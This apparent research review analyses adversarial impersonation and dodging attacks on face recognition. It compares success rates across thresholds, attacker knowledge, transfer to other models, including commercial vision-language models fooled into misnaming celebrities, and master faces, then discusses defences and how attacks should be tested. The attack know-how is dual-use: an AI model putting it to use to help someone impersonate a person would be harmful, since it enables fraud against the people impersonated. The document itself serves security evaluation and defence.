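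The pixel change needed to reach a target also depends on how easily the embedding turns towards it. Suppose small changes to the photograph turn the embedding by 2° per unit of change towards the nearer target and by 10° per unit towards the farther one. At a threshold of 0.4, the nearer target then takes 4.3 units and the farther one only 2.4. This sensitivity could differ between directions for one photograph, and between photographs of different people, as Garofalo and colleagues' dodging results suggest. The angles rank the targets by difficulty only if the embedding turns about equally easily towards each of them.

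### Thresholds in use

The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 are stricter than they may look. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cosine thresholds that four open face networks need for different false match rates. The last two columns show the results for the same two targets under the thresholds of the network trained with ArcFace.

| False match rate | Thresholds on the four networks | Turn for target 75° away | Turn for target 90° away |
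|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14–0.19 | None | 8.1° |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19–0.26 | None | 11.4° |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25–0.33 | None | 14.6° |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.30–0.39 | 3.0° | 18.0° |
| 1 in a million | 0.52–0.55 | 17.8° | 32.8° |

At the looser settings, this network would accept the nearer target without any attack. A threshold of 0.4 is slightly stricter than one in 100,000 on all four networks, and 0.7 is far stricter than one in a million.

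Cosines aren't comparable across networks. In Massoli and colleagues' system, about 4% of pairs of different people passed a threshold of 0.448 before the embedding attack. On the four networks here, fewer than one such pair in 100,000 would pass the same threshold.

There is some reason to doubt the jump in the last row of the table. Kim and colleagues drew 4,096 people at a time, which gives about 8.4 million pairs, so the one-in-a-million threshold depends on roughly eight pairs. They averaged across 1,000 draws, but a few people filed under two names in the underlying collection would be enough to raise the threshold.

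The stricter setting rejected many genuine matches. On a collection with large age differences between photographs of the same person, the ArcFace network accepted 93.4% of genuine pairs at a false-accept rate of one in 100,000, but only 34.2% at one in a million. On an easier collection, the share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 99.6% to 94.5%.

A stricter threshold also helps people who want to avoid recognition. *How Private is Private?* (2026) tested methods that alter a face so that a system no longer matches it to the original photograph. Tightening the threshold to cut the false match rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 raised the success rate of one of the best methods from 85.9% to 97.1%, and that of a much weaker one from 0.2% to 3.3%. An operator who raises the threshold to make impersonation harder therefore also makes evasion easier.

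### Impersonation at one in a million

Operators of high-security systems accept these drawbacks to keep impersonators out, but in August 2026 Kim and colleagues showed that a strict threshold often fails to do this. Their attack builds a new face image instead of slightly altering the attacker's photograph. It uses limited information about how the system scores other faces against the target, and aims to place the new image's embedding close to the target's.

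The attack succeeded between 32.63% and 89.27% of the time on three open systems at a false match rate of one in a million. It succeeded 92.8% of the time on a commercial system at the setting its provider recommends for law enforcement. The pictures hardly resembled the people they matched, yet some got higher match scores than a second real photograph of the same person.

The open systems looked almost equally vulnerable at looser thresholds. At one in 100,000, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time even on the system that resisted it best at one in a million. Loose thresholds saturate success rates, just as large perturbation budgets do.

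Kim and colleagues attribute part of the difference between systems to how unevenly their embeddings are spread. A limited amount of information reveals more about where a person's embedding lies when faces vary mainly along a few directions than when they vary more equally in all directions. The attack's success rate was 41.33% against a network trained to spread its embeddings out, compared with 84.93% and 89.27% against two other networks of the same design.

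Spread can't be the whole explanation, since the network with the less concentrated embeddings was the slightly easier of those two to attack. The system with the lowest success rate differed in design, training data and training method from the network the attacker used to build the pictures, which probably made the attacker's estimates less accurate. A separate defence designed to increase that mismatch reduced the success rate to 0.13%.

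The study compares systems and doesn't report which people were easiest to impersonate. Its explanation suggests that, within one network, people whose embeddings lie mostly along the common directions should be easier to reconstruct than people whose embeddings depend on rarer ones. A distinctive face might then offer some protection against this attack, although Garofalo and colleagues found that distance from other people hardly mattered for dodging.

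## What uneven success means for attacking, testing and protecting face recognition

Two face recognition systems can have the same average attack success rate but very different weaknesses, because attackers differ in what they can choose. Someone with a stolen bank card has to impersonate its owner. Someone who wants to get through an office door may only need to pass as any employee. A gang targeting one person may be able to choose which member impersonates them.

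### How many people an attacker can reach

In Li and colleagues' groups of 100 people, the average success rate at noise level 1.5 was 10.4%, so an attacker could pass as about ten of the other 99 on average (0.104 × 99 = 10.3).

If every attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance that an attacker could pass as nobody would be 0.896⁹⁹, or about 1 in 53,000. Almost every attacker would have a possible victim, and almost every victim a possible impersonator. But attempts that share an attacker or a victim are not independent. Here are three invented groups of 100 people, each with an average success rate of 10%:

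| Pattern | Attackers who can pass as somebody | Victims whom somebody can impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 10% chance | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Ten people can impersonate everyone, and the rest nobody | 10% | 100% |
| Everyone can impersonate the same ten people, and nobody else | 100% | 10% |

A random attacker with a random victim succeeds 10% of the time in all three groups. Choosing an accomplice helps greatly in the second group but not at all in the third, while accepting any victim helps greatly in the third but not at all in the second.

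Li and colleagues' measurements of four attackers and ten targets show some of each pattern. At noise level 2, the attackers could pass as five, four, five and eight of the targets (22 of the 40 pairs). If the attackers' successes were independent of one another, all four would miss a given target only 3% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2), so together they should reach 9.7 of the ten. They actually reached eight, and attacker d could reach all eight alone, so a group that already had d would have gained no targets by adding the other three.

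The two remaining targets needed noise levels of 2.09 and 2.12, just over the limit, so the attack would have succeeded against all ten with a slightly larger noise budget.

When a classifier recognizes many people, even a weak attacker can usually impersonate someone. A.R. Rahman could pass as only 6.5% of the celebrities VGG-Face recognizes, but that is about 170 people. Who the attacker is matters more when the victim is fixed. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, all three attackers could impersonate several chosen people, but two of them failed to impersonate others.

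Overlap also limits master faces, which suit an attacker who doesn't care whom they impersonate. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports that a single face could sometimes match more than 20% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used collection of photographs of 5,749 people. A second face that matched the same people would add nothing, so the method generates each new face to match people the earlier ones missed.

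According to *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023), an earlier method covered 43.82% of the people in LFW with nine faces. The paper's own method altered one photograph of Albert Einstein in nine ways. The nine images look identical to a human viewer but match different people.

### Whether two models make the same mistake

A white-box attacker can calculate which victim or accomplice would make the attack easiest. In a transfer attack, that calculation may not hold for the real model.

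In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) studied how a second model classifies images that have fooled a first. The second model may classify an image correctly, make the same mistake as the first or make a different one. They used three collections of clothing and object photographs, each with ten classes.

In most of its errors, the second model chose the same wrong class as the first. The more similar the two models were, the more often the second was wrong and the more often it chose that same wrong class. The correlation between these two rates was above 0.99.

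However, the two networks still made different mistakes from each other in every case. On one dataset, about 20% of single-step targeted attacks had this result even when the networks had the same design and starting weights. Larger perturbations made the networks share a mistake more often but did not reduce the number of different mistakes.

Waseda and colleagues attribute this to patterns that help a network classify images but mean nothing to people. An altered photograph of a cat may contain faint patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. If one network relies more on the dog patterns and the other on the frog patterns, they will give different wrong answers.

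When a classifier chooses among thousands of faces, an attack should be more likely to produce a wrong name other than the target's, because a pattern that suits the target probably suits many other people too. This fits Li and colleagues' transfer test, in which none of 10,000 altered photographs received the intended name. If the attempts were independent, that result would put the true success rate below about 0.03%. The uncertainty is larger if many photographs shared an attacker or a target.

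### What the attacker knows about the model

Tong and colleagues tested transfer between face models more systematically in FACESEC. They built classifiers for 100 people and used one test photograph of each person, always with the next person on the list as the target. The attack could change each pixel value by 8/255. These are the success rates for attackers with different knowledge of the classifier:

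| Network | Neither known | Training photographs known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 11% | 21% | 35% | 100% |
| FaceNet | 23% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace18 | 18% | 25% | 69% | 100% |
| ArcFace50 | 13% | 15% | 45% | 87% |
| ArcFace101 | 14% | 16% | 42% | 96% |

Knowing the architecture was more useful than knowing the training photographs on all five networks. On ArcFace18, the success rates were 69% and 25%.

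The comparison probably exaggerates how much knowing the architecture alone helps an attacker. Tong and colleagues started each classifier from a published face network of the same architecture. If they did the same for the attacker's substitute models, an attacker who "knew the architecture" also had a model that shared much of what the victim's network had learned. That would help explain the 100% on FaceNet.

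A separate dodging test still suggests that architecture matters. Attacks transferred 94% of the time between two FaceNet models trained on different photographs, but only about 50% of the time between ArcFace networks of different sizes trained on the same photographs.

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern among 15 verification networks. Attacks transferred well both within a family of architectures and between networks trained with similar methods.

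Tong and colleagues also simulated physical attacks that alter only glasses, stickers or a face mask. These succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time when the attacker knew everything about the classifier, but at most 2% of the time when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training photographs. Most success rates were below 10% against verification systems the attacker had not seen.

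None of this shows whether the same people remain easy targets on another model. FACESEC's next-label rule covers only 100 of the 9,900 possible pairs, with each person appearing once as an attacker and once as a target. A failure could therefore be due to a weak attacker, a hard target or a difficult pairing.

### Ten celebrities on commercial models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) compared groups of people after transfer. They altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass as each of the other nine. They computed the changes on public CLIP models, with a budget of 8/255, then asked four commercial models that can describe images to identify the person.

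| Model | Did not name the real person | Named the target |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Impersonation can therefore transfer between very different systems, though Li and colleagues' result might suggest otherwise. Unlike them, these researchers designed their attack to transfer, by computing each change on several models at once. Success also depended heavily on the budget, and at 4/255 the attack almost never produced the target's name.

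Attacks made white celebrities pass as other white celebrities 62% of the time, and the rate was the same among South Asian celebrities. For Black celebrities, it was at most 29% in every combination, including with each other.

This suggests that Black celebrities may be hard for anyone to impersonate on these models, which Li and colleagues' experiments left open. But no group had more than three people, and the South Asian figure comes from only two pairs, each tested on four models. Zhang and colleagues warn that pose, facial angle and the composition of the photographs could also explain the differences.

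### Two recent tests of face systems

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to build face recognition systems that resist attack. The organisers computed the attacks on a public ArcFace model and then tried them on the entries. They made 220,000 impersonation attempts with two methods, one that concentrates its changes in small patches and one that calculates them from several scaled copies of the image.

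| Entry | Equal error rate without attack | Impersonation, patches | Impersonation, scaled copies | Dodging, patches | Dodging, scaled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 19.8% | 6.1% | 40.6% | 14.0% |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 10.9% | 27.6% | 20.8% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.1% | 14.1% | 11.2% | 30.5% | 21.9% |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 46.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | 41.3% |

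The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts strangers as often as it rejects genuine matches. If the attacks were tested at that threshold, Team-Roma's system would have accepted about 4% of strangers without any attack, so the scaled-copies attack would have added only about two percentage points. The same attack would have added nothing on the two Gradient Ascent entries. A threshold that accepts one stranger in 24 is also far too loose for most security uses.

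Impersonation was harder than dodging against three of the four entries. With these two methods, it succeeded more often than dodging against the fourth, SaeidUCC's, which could barely tell people apart even without an attack. Tremoço and colleagues nevertheless conclude that impersonation was harder for every team. The published rates pool everyone in the test, so they don't show who was most at risk.

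In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) trained a network to produce a patch that makes one person's photograph match another's. They report success rates of 54% on ResNet-50 and 27% on FaceNet. The ResNet-50 they describe was trained to match pedestrians between cameras, so the 54% may not measure success against face recognition.

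The two rates would be hard to compare anyway, because an attempt succeeded if the similarity to the target exceeded a threshold, and the two networks produce very different similarity scores. Before the attack, the average similarity between the photograph and the target was 0.66 on ResNet-50 and 0.18 on FaceNet. The patch raised these to 0.77 and 0.48.

On FaceNet, the altered photographs remained more similar to the person photographed (a similarity of 0.69) than to the target, and the network still recognised that person 76% of the time. Many of these impersonations might therefore pass a check against the target's photograph but fail on a system that picks the best match from a list.

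### What a sound test would report

Testers should report the acceptance threshold and how often the system accepts strangers and rejects genuine users when it is not under attack. Otherwise, as in the competition, a high attack success rate may just mean that the system is bad at recognising faces.

The success matrix for the people in VGG-Face would have almost 6.9 million cells, too many to print, though researchers could publish it as a file. A paper could instead report the success rate against the median person, the most exposed tenth and the most exposed hundredth. It should also break down success rates by attacker in the same way, because a few attackers who can impersonate everyone pose a different problem from a few targets who are easy for everyone to impersonate.

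The number of targets matters as much as the number of attempts. *Adv-TGD* (2026) used 1,000 source photographs from each of two collections, but only five target identities in each. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) ran 3,300 physical tests on each system, with ten volunteers and only three victims.

Suppose success rates vary across targets with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With five randomly chosen targets, the standard error of the average success rate is about 9 points, however many photographs the attacker uses for each target. With 1,000 independent attempts, it would be at most 1.6 points. Researchers should therefore report how they chose the targets and whether they replaced any after a failure.

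The attack success rate for each person needs its own margin of error. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% upper confidence limit.

Picking out the most exposed person adds another error. If 100 people all had a true attack success rate of 10% and each faced 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one person's measured rate was 30% or more would be about two in three. Researchers can avoid this error by using half of the attempts to identify the most exposed people and the other half to measure their risk.

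### Stricter thresholds and personal thresholds

*RobFR* used the thresholds that gave the best overall accuracy on LFW, which makes them fairly loose. On one ArcFace network, the threshold was a cosine similarity of about 0.28. With a standard white-box attack under an L∞ budget, the median impersonation needed a smaller change than the median dodge on 14 of the 15 ordinary networks. A stricter threshold would reduce or reverse that difference.

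Raising the threshold for everyone lowers the average risk and the worst-off person's risk, but it also rejects more genuine users, including many who were at little risk. A personal threshold would be stricter only for people whom strangers often match.

For example, suppose strangers' similarity scores average 0 against Ana and 0.08 against Ben, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for both. Genuine scores average 0.60 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If all the scores follow normal distributions, the error rates are:

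| Threshold | False matches, Ana | False matches, Ben | False rejections, Ana | False rejections, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for both | 1 in 11,300 | 1 in 340 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.38 for both | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 11,300 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.30 for Ana, 0.38 for Ben | 1 in 11,300 | 1 in 11,300 | 0.6% | 3.3% |

Because nearly all the risk was Ben's, protecting him also cuts the average risk by about 94%. Ana keeps her low rate of false rejections, but Ben's is now more than five times as high. If a network is worse at distinguishing members of one ethnic group, personal thresholds would reject genuine users from that group more often. The fairer remedy is a network that distinguishes those users better.

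Nobody seems to have tested personal thresholds against targeted attacks. They should help most against an attacker who is willing to impersonate anyone, because they remove the easiest targets. They would help less against a strong attack on a fixed victim, because raising Ben's threshold from 0.30 to 0.38 forces the attacker to rotate the embedding only about 5° further.

### Agreement between different models

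Li and colleagues suggest accepting a face only if two different models agree, since none of their impersonations transferred between models. But they did not try to fool both models at once. An attack computed on several models together is more likely to work on another model. In one of Tong and colleagues' dodging tests on FaceNet, using four substitute models instead of one raised the success rate from 42% to 73%. Two models from the same family would offer even less protection than two different ones.

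The benefit also depends on whether the same people are vulnerable on both models. Suppose that on each model, an attack succeeds 55% of the time against a tenth of the people and 5% of the time against everyone else, for an average of 10%. Also suppose that for any given person, success on one model doesn't affect the chance of success on the other.

| People vulnerable on the two models | Average success against both | Success against the worst-off |
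|---|---|---|
| The same people | 3.25% | 30.25% |
| Different people | 0.75% | 2.75% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 1%, which is wrong in both cases. When the same people are vulnerable on both networks, requiring the networks to agree cuts those people's risk by less than half but everyone else's by 95%, so the system becomes safer on average but more unequal. People who physically resemble many others are likely to be vulnerable on both networks. Someone whose vulnerability comes from one network's training data would benefit more from adding a second network trained on different data.

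If each model rejects 3% of genuine users, a system that requires both models to accept a user will reject between 3% and 6% of them. The rate is 3% when both models reject the same photographs.

### Several photographs or views

Li and colleagues' attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 2.28% when the same change had to work on two photographs. If the attacker could change each photograph separately, and the results were independent, the rate would be about 16%. Much of the protection therefore comes from forcing the attacker to reuse one change. This constraint is realistic for printed glasses, but not for an attacker who can alter each image before the system receives it.

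Some kinds of change also work across different photographs better than others. Tong and colleagues computed single changes, each meant to hide 20 different people. Small changes across the whole image worked on 3% to 21% of the photographs, depending on the classifier, while coloured grids on face masks worked on 56% to 91%. These were dodging attacks, so impersonation rates would probably be lower.

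Requiring several views should lower both average and worst-case risk when the attacker has to reuse one change. How much it protects the most exposed people is unknown, because Li and colleagues report only averages.

Requiring a user to pass every view can cause many false rejections. If a genuine user has an independent 97% chance of passing each view, requiring all three rejects 8.7% of genuine attempts. Accepting two out of three lowers this to 0.3% but also helps attackers. An attacker with an independent 40% chance per view would pass all three 6.4% of the time and at least two 35.2% of the time. People whose photographs vary a lot would face the most false rejections under either rule.

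### Adversarial training

Adversarial training pushes decision boundaries away from ordinary images, and *RobFR* found that it had a large effect on face recognition. The median impersonation required a change of 1.25 out of 255 per pixel value for one network trained with the ArcFace loss, compared with 11.42 for an adversarially trained network using the same loss.

Verification accuracy fell from 99.7% to 87.7%. Accuracy combines false rejections with false matches, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many more genuine users the system would turn away. Across the six adversarially trained networks, accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 91.3%. The weakest entry in the 2025 competition, SaeidUCC's, also used adversarial training, so a poor implementation can reduce accuracy far more.

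These results don't show whether adversarial training protects the most vulnerable person. Median robustness can rise ninefold while the most vulnerable tenth of people gain very little, and adversarial training on images of everyday objects left some classes much less robust than others.

Adversarial training can also leave a classifier open to attacks unlike those it was trained on. Tong and colleagues retrained five classifiers on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. Dodging attacks with face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of them. On FaceNet, the fifth, retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24%, but it worked much less well against glasses and stickers.
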